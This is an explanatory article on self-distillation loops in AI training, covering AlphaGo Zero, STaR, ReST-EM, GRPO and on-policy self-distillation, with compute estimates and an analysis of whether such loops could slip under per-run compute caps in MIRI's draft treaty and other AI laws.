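# Self-distillation loops under a per-run training compute cap

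## What are self-distillation loops, and what does a per-run training cap limit?

A self-distillation loop improves an AI model by training it on its own best work. The model attempts a set of problems with far more computation than it would normally get, a check picks out the good attempts, and the next version of the model learns to produce similar attempts without the extra computation. The process then repeats with the new version. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way, and developers of language models use related methods for mathematics and programming.

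Self-distillation loops matter for law because several proposals for restraining dangerous AI would limit the computation used in any single training run. These per-run caps rest on the observation that more capable models have generally needed larger runs. A developer who could improve a model through many small runs, each under the cap, might end up with the kind of model the cap was meant to prevent.

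### One turn of the loop

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that together turn text into a prediction of what comes next. It takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers usually build a model in two stages. In pre-training, they set the parameters from scratch by training the model to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Post-training is any later training, for instance to make the model follow instructions or reason at length. Synthetic data is training text that comes from a model rather than from people.

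Suppose a developer has a pre-trained model and many math problems with known answers. One iteration of the loop works as follows.

1. The model answers each problem a hundred times. (It could also reason at great length, or search through possible lines of solution.) This is amplification: spending extra computation at answering time to get better output than a single try would give. On a hard problem perhaps three of the hundred attempts come out right.
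2. A verifier rejects the other ninety-seven. In this example the verifier is the list of known answers. Elsewhere it may be the rules of a game, a proof checker, a set of tests that a program has to pass, or another model acting as judge.
3. The developer trains the next version of the model on the attempts that survive. This is distillation, and if it works, the new version solves problems of that sort more often at the first try.

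The next turn of the loop starts from the improved model, which may now find a right answer within a hundred attempts to problems where all hundred failed before. Researchers use the term "expert iteration" for alternating between amplification and distillation. Each version of the model is a generation, and successive generations form a lineage.

The model learns only from text it could already write, but it can still improve because the verifier separates its three right answers from its ninety-seven wrong ones, which the model could not do reliably. The result therefore depends heavily on the verifier, since training also reinforces any wrong answers the verifier accepts.

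The developer can also choose how to make the new generation. One option is to keep training the last generation's parameters (carried-over weights). The other is to train a new student from random parameters on data that the last generation produced. The two options require vastly different amounts of compute, and the cap affects them differently.

### What a turn costs

The usual unit for counting computation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Two rules of thumb cover nearly everything that follows. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, give them as the standard approximation for language models, with N for the number of parameters:

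- training costs about 6 × N FLOP per token;
- generating text costs about 2 × N FLOP per token.

Epoch AI's *Estimation* page explains where the factors come from. Running a token through the model, called the forward pass, takes roughly two operations per connection, a multiplication and an addition. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice as many operations, bringing the total to about six per connection. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of predicting how models improve with scale, still uses this accounting.

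As an example, take a model with 10 billion parameters, and let each attempt at a problem run to 10,000 tokens.

| Step | Tokens | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the first generation | 10 trillion | 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹³ | 6 × 10²³ |
| Generating 100 attempts at each of a million problems | 1 trillion | 2 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² | 2 × 10²² |
| Training on one correct attempt per problem | 10 billion | 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹⁰ | 6 × 10²⁰ |

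With carried-over weights, the training step in this turn uses a thousandth as much compute as the original pre-training. The generating step uses about 33 times as much compute as the training step. If the model makes k attempts for every one that the developer keeps, and the developer trains on each kept attempt once, generating uses k/3 times as much compute as training. A rule that counts only training will therefore miss most of the compute in a loop with heavy sampling.

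Both rules are rough. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for any given token, and Epoch AI counts only those active parameters. Long texts also take extra compute. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023) estimated the compute for one round of sampling and fine-tuning on school mathematics problems. It arrived at about 1.66 × N per generated token, because the model can store and reuse some earlier work, plus a term that grows with the length of the text. In ordinary cases, none of this changes an answer by a factor of ten, and the legal thresholds are at least a factor of ten apart.

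### The cap in MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed per-run cap comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers think that superhuman AI built with current methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty's training rules are based on three numbers.

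| Computation in one run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report, approval or monitoring |
| Above 10²² FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
| Any training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |

In the monitored band, a developer would hand over the training code and give supervised access to the data. The run could start only with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only techniques on an approved list. A version of the text on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the same numbers but a looser procedure, which lets the developer go ahead if the international agency has not replied after 30 days.

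The separate limit on post-training is meant for models that predate the agreement. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with parameters that anyone can download. A treaty cannot recall those models, but it can forbid anyone from modifying them heavily. This matters for self-distillation loops because a lineage can start from an old model that is already above the cap, rather than from a small one, and build on it in post-training runs of less than 10²³ FLOP.

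Scher and colleagues would rather limit abilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A developer can estimate the training FLOP in advance, so they cap that instead, at 10²⁴. Nobody knows how many FLOP a dangerous model would take either. In explaining the thresholds, MIRI acknowledges that the figure is a gamble and compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. The team therefore chose a number below the training compute of near-frontier models in 2025. It estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, or four and five times the cap. The team did not consider either model dangerous in the relevant sense.

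The gap between the cap and DeepSeek-R1's training compute is meant to allow for progress in training efficiency. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year, and suspects that the recent pace is faster. It imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years after it wrote the proposal. At a factor of three per year, 10²⁴ FLOP would by then achieve what required 3 to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the time of writing, so the gap could already be closed when the agreement is signed. Some capable models already fall under the cap. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) uses an Epoch AI estimate of 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP for gpt-oss-20b, the smaller version of gpt-oss-120B. The larger model scores higher at every answering budget in that comparison, but the smaller one is a working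 reasoning model that a developer could train from scratch under the cap, with the inspectors' approval.

The thresholds also reflect what is practical to enforce. The draft would let people keep unmonitored clusters of up to 16 H100s (Nvidia's standard AI chip of the period), worth about $500,000 in 2025. Such a cluster takes about a week to reach the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP in a training run, so a hobbyist is unlikely to cross it by accident. Reaching the upper threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP takes two years, which would make deliberate cheating very slow.

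The draft lets its technical body lower the cap if it becomes less effective, but a lower cap is harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that as the computation needed for a violation shrinks, finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to become unworkable. They cite evidence that satellites reliably detect data centres of about 10,000 H100s or more but may miss smaller ones.

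Before MIRI's team proposed 10²⁴ FLOP, a treaty draft by Miotti and Wasil had set its moratorium at the same figure. Their draft would also require developers to follow safety rules above a lower "danger threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP.

### Caps and triggers

Most compute thresholds in existing law trigger extra duties rather than cap training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries systemic risk, and requires its developer to take steps such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. The developer may still train the model, and may train larger ones later. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, works similarly, with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft cites an estimate that about 30 models had exceeded the European threshold as of 2025, the first of them GPT-4.

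Developers have a much stronger incentive to get more out of small runs under a cap than under a trigger, because staying below a cap is the only lawful way to keep training. Staying below a trigger only saves them some paperwork and scrutiny, which is hardly enough reason to redesign a training programme. MIRI's draft has both, a trigger at 10²² (with a veto for the inspectors) and a cap at 10²⁴.

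### The worry as an argument

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, put the concern into the policy debate. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, separated two uses of extra answering-time computation. Companies can spend it when customers use a model, or they can spend it inside the laboratory to train the next one. He thought the effects of the laboratory use ambiguous, with "recursive self-improvement via iterated distillation and amplification" at the far end of the range. Applied to a per-run cap, the reasoning goes:

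1. Every training run in the lineage stays below the cap, so every run is legal.
2. Each generation is more capable than the one before it.
3. The gains add up over the generations, far enough to reach the abilities that the cap was meant to prevent.
4. No rule adds the runs together.

If all four hold, a developer can get to the forbidden abilities without ever breaking the law.

Whether every run is legal depends on how much compute it uses and on the treaty's wording. In the example above, training on the selected answers took 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so under MIRI's draft the developer would not have to report it. Sixteen such turns of the loop would stay below the monitoring threshold even if an inspector added them up. Training each fresh student takes around 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is legal only with the consent of two governments. The draft also restricts research into training methods "specifically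 optimized to evade the computational thresholds", so a developer who openly set out to build a loop as a workaround could be in breach even if every run stayed below the cap.

Testing whether each generation beats the last requires an experiment that measures a model before and after a turn of the loop, on problems that were not in the training set, with no stronger outside model writing or grading the data. Ruiloba Portilla approaches the question indirectly, by looking at how much extra computation at answering time helps. On a test of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to match what models at 10²⁵ FLOP did with 111,000. That is about 14 times as many, although the post reports 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times. By either figure amplification helps a lot, but scores stopped rising past a certain number of tokens in every period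 the post examines. The data leave out repeated sampling with filtering, the form of amplification used in the example above. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the preconditions for a loop are in place, with the cost of running a standard set of tests falling by a median factor of 73 a year, but that public data cannot show whether any laboratory is running one.

A model can improve in every round of a self-distillation loop while its total gain stays below a fixed limit. If the first round raises a test score by 8 points and each later round adds half as much as the one before, every generation is better than its parent, but the total gain never reaches 16 points. Only experiments over many rounds can distinguish a total that levels off like this from one that keeps growing, and they need to measure abilities outside the narrow field in which the verifier works. The total gain needed to produce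 a dangerous model also matters. MIRI set its cap below models that it considered safe, so a lineage that reached the level of DeepSeek-R1 would have used up the safety margin without yet producing what the treaty is meant to prevent.

California's threshold counts later fine-tuning as well as the original run, so it is too strong to say that no rule sums the runs. MIRI's definition of a training run also includes "iterative self-play", which might cover several turns of a loop at once. Such rules still have to be enforced, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that none of the governments it reviews has an independent technical means of checking that developers have disclosed all the relevant runs, or that they have not used distillation to get round a threshold.

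## How did AlphaGo Zero climb by searching and then learning from the search?

AlphaGo Zero is the standard example of a self-distillation loop that kept improving over hundreds of rounds. It plays Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 board, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Earlier versions of AlphaGo, including the one that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to copy the moves of strong human players. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. It started from random moves and was given only the rules.

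### One network and a search

The program contains a single neural network. It takes in a position, along with the seven positions before it, and produces two outputs:

- a probability for each of the 362 possible moves (361 points, or a pass), together called p;
- a number v between −1 and 1 that estimates who will win, where 1 means a certain win for the player about to move.

The network can play on its own if the program takes the most probable move. To get better moves, AlphaGo Zero combines the network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a branching tree of possible continuations, mostly the promising ones. During training, the program ran 1,600 simulations before each move, which together took about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation has three steps.

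1. The program starts from the current position and follows the tree it has built so far, always taking the move with the highest score Q + U.
2. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds that position and runs the network on it once to get p and v.
3. It carries v back along the path, adds one to the visit count of every move on the way, and updates each move's average value.

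Q is that average value, a measure of how good the positions beyond a move have looked so far. U is a bonus for moves that deserve a closer look:

U = c × P × √(visits to all moves from this position) / (1 + visits to this move)

Here P is the probability the network initially assigned to the move, and the constant c sets how widely the search explores. Early on, the bonus outweighs Q, so the search tries the moves with the highest P. A move's bonus shrinks as its visits increase, so Q gradually becomes the main factor in the choice.

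After the simulations, the program turns the visit counts into a new set of move probabilities, called π. A move with 800 of 1,600 visits gets a probability of 0.5. For the first 30 moves of a training game, the program picks each move at random according to π, which keeps the games varied. After that, it plays the most-visited move.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B only 10%, but A fails because of a strong reply three moves later. The first simulations mostly follow A. When they reach the position after the strong reply, the network gives it a low value v, which lowers A's average. The search then shifts to B, which might end with 1,200 of the 1,600 visits. Search improves on the network mainly because the network can evaluate a bad position correctly once the search reaches it, even if its initial move probabilities missed the problem. Averaging over many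 positions also cancels some of the network's errors, and where a line of play reaches the end of the game, the true result replaces the network's estimate.

### Learning from the search

Every position in a finished game becomes a training example with two targets. One is π, the search's move probabilities. The other is z, the result of the game, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce this loss:

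loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared gap between the predicted result and the actual one. The second, summed over all moves, is smallest when p equals π, so reducing it pulls the network's first impression towards the conclusion of the search. In the example, training would push B up from 10% towards 75%. The third term is a small penalty on large parameters, which discourages the network from memorising its examples. (Its c is a different constant from the one in the search.)

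The search probabilities, one of the two training targets, come from the network's own judgements and may be wrong. The other target, the game result, comes from the rules, so training on it keeps correcting those judgements. If the network overrates some kind of position, the program will steer into such positions and lose. Training will then lower v for them, and later searches will avoid them.

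With the new network, the same 1,600 simulations produce stronger play, because a better p directs fewer of them to poor moves and a better v makes each one more informative. The next round of games therefore provides better training targets than the last.

The team also guarded against letting a weaker network generate the training games. In each iteration, the best network so far played 25,000 games against itself, and training drew positions at random from the latest 500,000 games. After every 1,000 training steps, the newest version played 400 games against the current best and replaced it as the source of training games only if it won more than 55% of them. The team added random noise to the search so that it would try moves the network would otherwise have dismissed. Each version continued from the previous version's weights.

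### The record, and the plateau

Silver and colleagues ran the method twice. The first run took three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, the program overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version in a match by 100 games to 0. The second run used a network about twice as deep and lasted 40 days, with 29 million games, or about 1,160 iterations of 25,000 games each.

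The team rated the programs on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means the stronger player wins about 75% of games.

| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days, with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master (same method, but with human data; beat top professionals 60–0) | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol in 2016) | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan (beat the European champion in 2015) | 3,144 |
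| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days, network alone | 3,055 |

After training, the final network could choose a move in a single pass, without any search, and play nearly as well as AlphaGo Fan, which had needed a search spread over 176 graphics processors. Adding search raised its rating by another 2,130 points. Taken literally, that gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. The full program had five seconds per move in these tests, about twelve times as long as in its training games.

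The team also trained a network of the same design on human games. This network started out stronger and was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within the first day.

Ord describes the end of the 40-day run as a plateau, where the network could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting what the search would choose. Silver and colleagues do not make this claim, and their training schedule could also explain why progress slowed. They cut the size of each parameter adjustment in stages, to a hundredth of its starting value by step 600,000. The run lasted 3.1 million steps, so about four-fifths of the training used very small adjustments. This one run is not enough to tell how much of the flattening came from the schedule and how much from the network's limits.

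### Does a larger network climb higher?

The larger of the two AlphaGo Zero networks ended up stronger, as expected if a network's size limits how much it can learn from the search. But it also trained more than ten times as long, so the two runs don't separate the effect of size from the effect of training time.

In another experiment in the same paper, the team trained four new student networks, each with a different design, on the last 2 million games of an earlier run. Switching to a more modern type of layer added over 600 Elo points. Combining the move and value predictions in one network instead of two added around another 600. Since all four students learned from the same games, the differences came from their designs. The separate networks had more parameters in total than the combined one but played worse, so size alone does not determine how much a student can learn from the data.

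The cleanest evidence on how network size affects strength comes from games simpler than Go. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) used AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, to train hundreds of players on Connect Four and Pentago, a five-in-a-row game. They varied network width from 4 to 256 units per layer, trained each size for 10,000 steps, and repeated each run six times. Strength rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters until the players came close to perfect play. By their formula, a network with twice as many parameters as its opponent should take about 65% of the points. Longer training helped each size less and less, so the loop had a ceiling for each network size, which was higher for larger networks.

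*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that such trends let a developer predict the best network size for a compute budget. When Neumann and Gros extended their own trend to the budgets of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, both networks were well below the predicted best size. This suggests that DeepMind could have trained a stronger player with the same compute by using a larger network and fewer games. However, this is a long extrapolation, from small networks on small boards to a very different kind of network playing Go.

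### AlphaZero and the other origins of the idea

AlphaZero extended the method from Go to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaGo Zero had relied on a few facts specific to Go: the rules, the scoring method, the board's grid layout, and the fact that a rotated or reflected position is equally good. Silver and colleagues listed these as the parts they would have to replace for another game. AlphaZero showed that the rest of the method carried over, and other researchers have since used it as a general recipe for two-player games.

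Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber had the same idea independently. They introduced expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* in May 2017, five months before Silver and Hassabis (2017) announced DeepMind's program in *AlphaGo Zero*. In expert iteration, the tree search is the expert and the network is its apprentice. The researchers applied it to Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board with an unbroken chain of pieces. They beat MoHex, a champion Hex program, using about 1/100,000 of AlphaGo Zero's compute.

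The Hex loop also reset the network to random weights in each round and trained it again from the accumulated games, whereas AlphaGo Zero carried its weights forward through a long run of improvement. This difference matters for a per-run cap because it shows that a loop can also improve through a series of freshly trained students, although Hex was a much smaller game.

Ord credits a third source, Paul Christiano, who came to the idea in 2017 while working on AI safety. Christiano's version is called iterated amplification, and Ord takes the word "distillation" from him.

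### Trading training for search

Search can also make up for a lack of training, and Jones (2021) measured by how much in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero players on Hex boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. MoHex can play perfectly on boards this small, so it provided a fixed standard. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and played them against one another.

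Between random and perfect play, ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points. A player with twice its opponent's training compute won about two-thirds of the time. Each row and column added to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Perfect play on a 9 by 9 board therefore took over 100,000 times as much compute as on a 3 by 3 board.

Jones then varied how much the snapshots searched when playing on the 9 by 9 board. Each tenfold increase in training compute let a player reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the search. Jones had expected search to take much less compute than training for the same gain in strength. On reflection, he thought it made sense that the two trade off so closely, because a search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to prepare the network for every position it may meet.

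A cap on training compute doesn't restrict this kind of search, so a developer could use it to recover some of the strength lost to the cap, but only to a limited extent. Jones tested searches of between 1 and 512 positions. At his exchange rate between search and training compute, going from the smallest search to the largest makes up for at most a 200-fold difference in training compute, and probably less, because the gains level off in the largest searches. Distillation partly overcomes this limit because, once the network has learned what a large search finds, the next search starts from a better network.

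### How much compute did it take?

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo Zero's search used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP per move and that training on the resulting position used about 10¹¹ FLOP.

Both numbers match estimates from the published design of the larger network. Its main part has 79 layers, nearly all of which apply 256 filters, each with 3 × 3 × 256 weights, at all 361 points of the board. At two operations per weight, that is about 4.3 × 10⁸ FLOP per layer and 3.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP for one pass through the network. The search makes 1,600 passes, or 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP. Training on a position takes about three times as much compute as one pass, or 10¹¹ FLOP.

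The total also depends on game length, which Silver and colleagues do not give, so the table uses an assumed 200 moves per game. Its figure for the three-day run comes from applying the same method to the smaller network, which has 39 main layers.

| | Three-day run | 40-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Games of self-play | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Search per move | 2.7 × 10¹³ FLOP | 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP |
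| All search, at 200 moves per game | 2.6 × 10²² FLOP | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Positions used in training | 1.4 billion | 6.3 billion |
| All parameter updates | 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

The search figures depend on the length of the games, but the figures for parameter updates do not, because the paper states how many positions the network trained on. At 300 moves per game, the 40-day run would have used 4.7 × 10²³ FLOP for search. The test matches between new and old versions add only about 4% to the number of games.

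In the 40-day run, search used about 500 times as much compute as the parameter updates. This is close to the ratio of 533 given by the k/3 rule for repeated sampling with k = 1,600. Under the thresholds in MIRI's draft treaty, the run would need the inspectors' approval if search counted, but wouldn't need to be reported if only the updates did. Erben and colleagues would count the search because it produces training data tailored to the network's current state.

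Both totals are below the 10²⁴ FLOP cap, so a loop with a training budget that the treaty could allow went from random moves to play far beyond any human's. One iteration of 25,000 games took about 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, including the search. If iterations counted as separate runs, each of the 1,160 would be below even the 10²² FLOP threshold for reporting.

### What Go supplied

AlphaGo Zero succeeded partly because the rules of Go specify exactly what every move does to the board, so the search can look many moves ahead and still compute the exact position each sequence of moves would reach. A program that plans a business negotiation or a chemistry experiment has to predict what happens next, and its errors grow with every step.

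The rules also provide a perfect verifier, since they determine who won any finished game. Silver and colleagues had to choose a scoring method that works for every possible final position, because the usual human conventions leave some undefined. To save compute, they let the program resign games that looked lost. They played 10% of games to the end anyway, to check that fewer than 5% of resignations gave up a game the program could have won.

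Self-play supplies an opponent of the right strength at every stage. A beginner who plays only against a master loses every game and learns little. AlphaGo Zero always faced an equal opponent that improved as it did, so no one had to devise harder exercises. Earlier researchers had warned that self-play can cycle, with each new version beating the last but losing to an older one, but Silver and colleagues saw smooth progress throughout.

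Finally, the program could never run out of training material. Each game produced a couple of hundred positions, most of them new after the opening, and required only computation. Like Go, mathematics problems with known answers allow reliable checking, but someone has to write them, and they do not get harder as the model improves.

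## How do language models train on their own checked answers?

Language models do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. In 2022 few datasets contained such steps, because people had to write them by hand. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gets them from the model itself. It adapts expert iteration, replacing the tree search with a list of known answers. Each round has four steps.

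1. The model sees about ten worked examples and then reasons through each problem in a training set once.
2. The developer keeps every chain of thought that ends in the right answer.
3. For each failed problem, the model gets the right answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to it. If that works, the developer keeps the reasoning and deletes the hint, as if the model had needed no help.
4. The developer fine-tunes the original pre-trained model on everything kept, and the result starts the next round.

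Without step 3, the model learns nothing from the problems it fails and stops improving once it solves no new ones. When Zelikman and colleagues taught a model to add without hints, it mostly had to master sums of one length before it made progress on the next. With hints, it learned several lengths at once and got 89.5% of sums right after 16 rounds.

The method was also tested on CommonsenseQA, which has five-option multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters.

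| Share of answers correct | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J shown worked examples | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| GPT-J fine-tuned on the answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, the small model nearly matched the 73.0% scored by GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger and was fine-tuned on the answers. The GSM8K result is mainly of historical interest because small models now solve most of that test.

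STaR's verifier checks only the final answer, so it also accepts bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. On a five-option question, a blind guess passes 20% of the time. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling more varied attempts made the model worse, because more of the accepted chains contained errors. The method also needs a model that sometimes succeeds, and GPT-2 was too weak to start even on addition. *EpiCaR* (2026), whose main baseline is STaR, reports that training for accuracy in this way often harms calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

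### Filtering as expectation-maximisation

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, applied a similar loop to Google's much larger PaLM 2 models and gave it a mathematical basis. Their method, ReST-EM, samples many attempts per problem instead of using the hints, which in early trials produced too many right answers with wrong reasoning. "EM" stands for expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. In ReST-EM, the problem and the check are given, and the solution is hidden.

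Let p_θ(y|x) be the probability that a model with parameters θ writes solution y to problem x, and let r(x,y) be 1 if the solution passes the check and 0 if it fails. The chance of solving the problem in one try is

P_θ(x) = Σ p_θ(y|x) r(x,y),

summed over all possible solutions. The aim is to raise the logarithm of this number, but nobody can add up every possible text. EM works with a lower bound instead. Take any distribution q over the correct solutions. Because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality),

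log P_θ(x) ≥ Σ q(y) log [p_θ(y|x) / q(y)],

where the sum now covers only correct solutions. Each round raises the right-hand side in two steps.

- **Reweight.** Hold the current parameters θ_t fixed and choose the best q. The answer is q(y) = p_θt(y|x) r(x,y) / P_θt(x). This is the model's own distribution with the wrong solutions removed and the correct ones scaled up until they sum to 1. Sampling from the model and discarding failures produces draws from exactly this distribution.
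- **Refit.** Hold q fixed and choose new parameters. Only the term Σ q(y) log p_θ(y|x) depends on them, and maximising it is ordinary fine-tuning on the samples that passed.

After the reweighting step, the bound equals log P for the current model. Refitting cannot lower the bound, and the new log P is at least as high as the bound. If the developer could carry out both steps exactly, no round would make the model worse on its training problems, as measured by average log P.

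The formula for q also limits what repetition can achieve. Suppose the model solves a problem in 3 of 100 attempts and the refit is perfect. The new model then reproduces q, which gives wrong solutions zero probability, so the success rate rises from 3% to 100% in one round. A second round would change nothing, because the filter would have nothing left to remove. The first round also keeps the accepted solutions in the same proportions, so a lucky guess with faulty reasoning becomes about 33 times as likely, just as a sound solution does.

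Real refits are imperfect, so a second round can still pick up some of what the first one missed. After that, progress has to come from problems the model has not yet solved. Those supply no training examples, but training on solved problems changes the same parameters and may help with harder ones. If the model has a 0.1% chance per attempt of solving a hard problem, it has about a 3% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts. If training on easier problems raises the rate per attempt to 3%, the chance of at least one success in 32 rises to 62%, and the problem will probably enter the next training set. The EM argument does not guarantee this generalisation, and only experiments can show how far it goes.

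Singh and colleagues ran one such experiment on MATH, a set of competition problems. They drew 32 solutions to each of 7,500 training problems and kept at most ten correct ones per problem, so that easy problems would not dominate. After three rounds, the larger PaLM 2 model solved 41.9% of unseen test problems, a small gain of 1.6 points over the 40.3% it reached after a single round with three times as many samples. On APPS, a programming benchmark with only 2,342 training problems, most of the gain came in the first round. The second round lowered the test score while the training score kept rising, a sign of overfitting.

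After training, the model could still learn from amplification. The original model scored 44.0% on MATH with a majority vote over 64 answers, above the trained model's 41.9% with a single answer. The same vote raised the trained model to 48.8%. As with AlphaGo Zero, distillation captured part of the gain from extra computation, and the improved model then gained from extra computation too.

### Reinforcement learning does this continuously

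Most developers of reasoning models now use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which runs the same cycle in much smaller steps. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for R1. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and a checker gives each one a reward r of 1 or 0. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each answer:

A = (r − group average) / group standard deviation.

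If two of eight answers are right, each right one gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes every token of a right answer more likely and every token of a wrong one less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The updated model soon writes the next group of answers.

Zelikman and colleagues had already pointed out the connection to reinforcement learning. At the start of a STaR or ReST-EM round, fine-tuning on correct samples moves the parameters in the same direction as basic reinforcement learning, which is the direction that raises expected reward fastest. After that first step, ReST-EM keeps training on samples from the old model, while reinforcement learning replaces them as the model changes. With reinforcement learning, a hard problem that becomes solvable midway through a run can therefore contribute before the next round.

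Reinforcement learning also uses wrong answers, which STaR and ReST-EM discard. With eight samples per problem, subtracting the group average makes the estimated direction of the update much less noisy. It would not change the direction if samples were unlimited, since making right answers more likely already makes wrong ones less likely. V-STaR, one of the descendants of STaR listed in *RL-STaR* (2024), instead trains a separate verifier on both correct and incorrect solutions.

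The model still learns nothing from a problem if all eight answers fail, because every advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight succeed. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) saw this in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, where more than half the batches gave no signal within 100 training steps.

### Teaching a model with its own hindsight

Zhao and colleagues proposed a different way to learn from failed problems. Their method, on-policy self-distillation, uses one model in two roles. The student sees only the problem. The teacher also sees a reference solution, which researchers call privileged information because the model will not have it when people use it. A training step works like this:

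1. The student writes an attempt.
2. The teacher reads the attempt and, at each token, gives its own probabilities for what should come next. It writes nothing itself.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at every token.

In symbols, training reduces the average over all positions n of

D( p(· | problem, solution, attempt so far) ‖ p(· | problem, attempt so far) ),

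where D measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The solution in the prompt does the work that search did in Go, by making the teacher better than the student even though they start with identical parameters. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) explains the method's popularity by its detailed feedback at every token, its free teacher, and its use of text that the student would actually write. STaR's hint step also shows the model the answer, but it trains on the text written with the hint. Here the student learns from its own attempts, including the wrong ones.

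Zhao and colleagues tested self-distillation on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, using three mathematics competitions. The 8-billion-parameter model's average rose from 61.8% to 64.8%, compared with 64.0% under GRPO. The 1.7-billion-parameter model gained more, from 37.1% to 43.4%, while GRPO barely changed its score. These figures use the best checkpoint for each competition, which inflates the results for both methods. At the end of the 100-step run, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 63.4%, and a 4-billion-parameter model had gained only 0.2 points.

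The run took very little compute. It used 100 steps of 32 problems, with up to 1,024 tokens per attempt, for at most 3.3 million tokens in total. For the 8-billion-parameter model, generating, grading and training on these tokens takes about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the usual rules of thumb. Even if every reference solution were 16,000 tokens long, having the teacher process them would raise the total to only about 10¹⁸ FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the reporting threshold in MIRI's draft.

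The experiment has two weaknesses, though, as evidence that a loop can keep improving by itself. A more powerful model wrote the reference solutions, so some of the gain may come from that model. The teacher also kept its initial weights throughout, which made training more stable but meant that it never improved along with the student. Training beyond 100 steps could make performance collapse.

In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) report controlled tests on mathematics and code with models of up to 8 billion parameters. On-policy self-distillation helped only under narrow conditions, such as when the teacher's and student's styles of reasoning were compatible. Under other conditions, answers grew longer without improving, or performance declined or collapsed.

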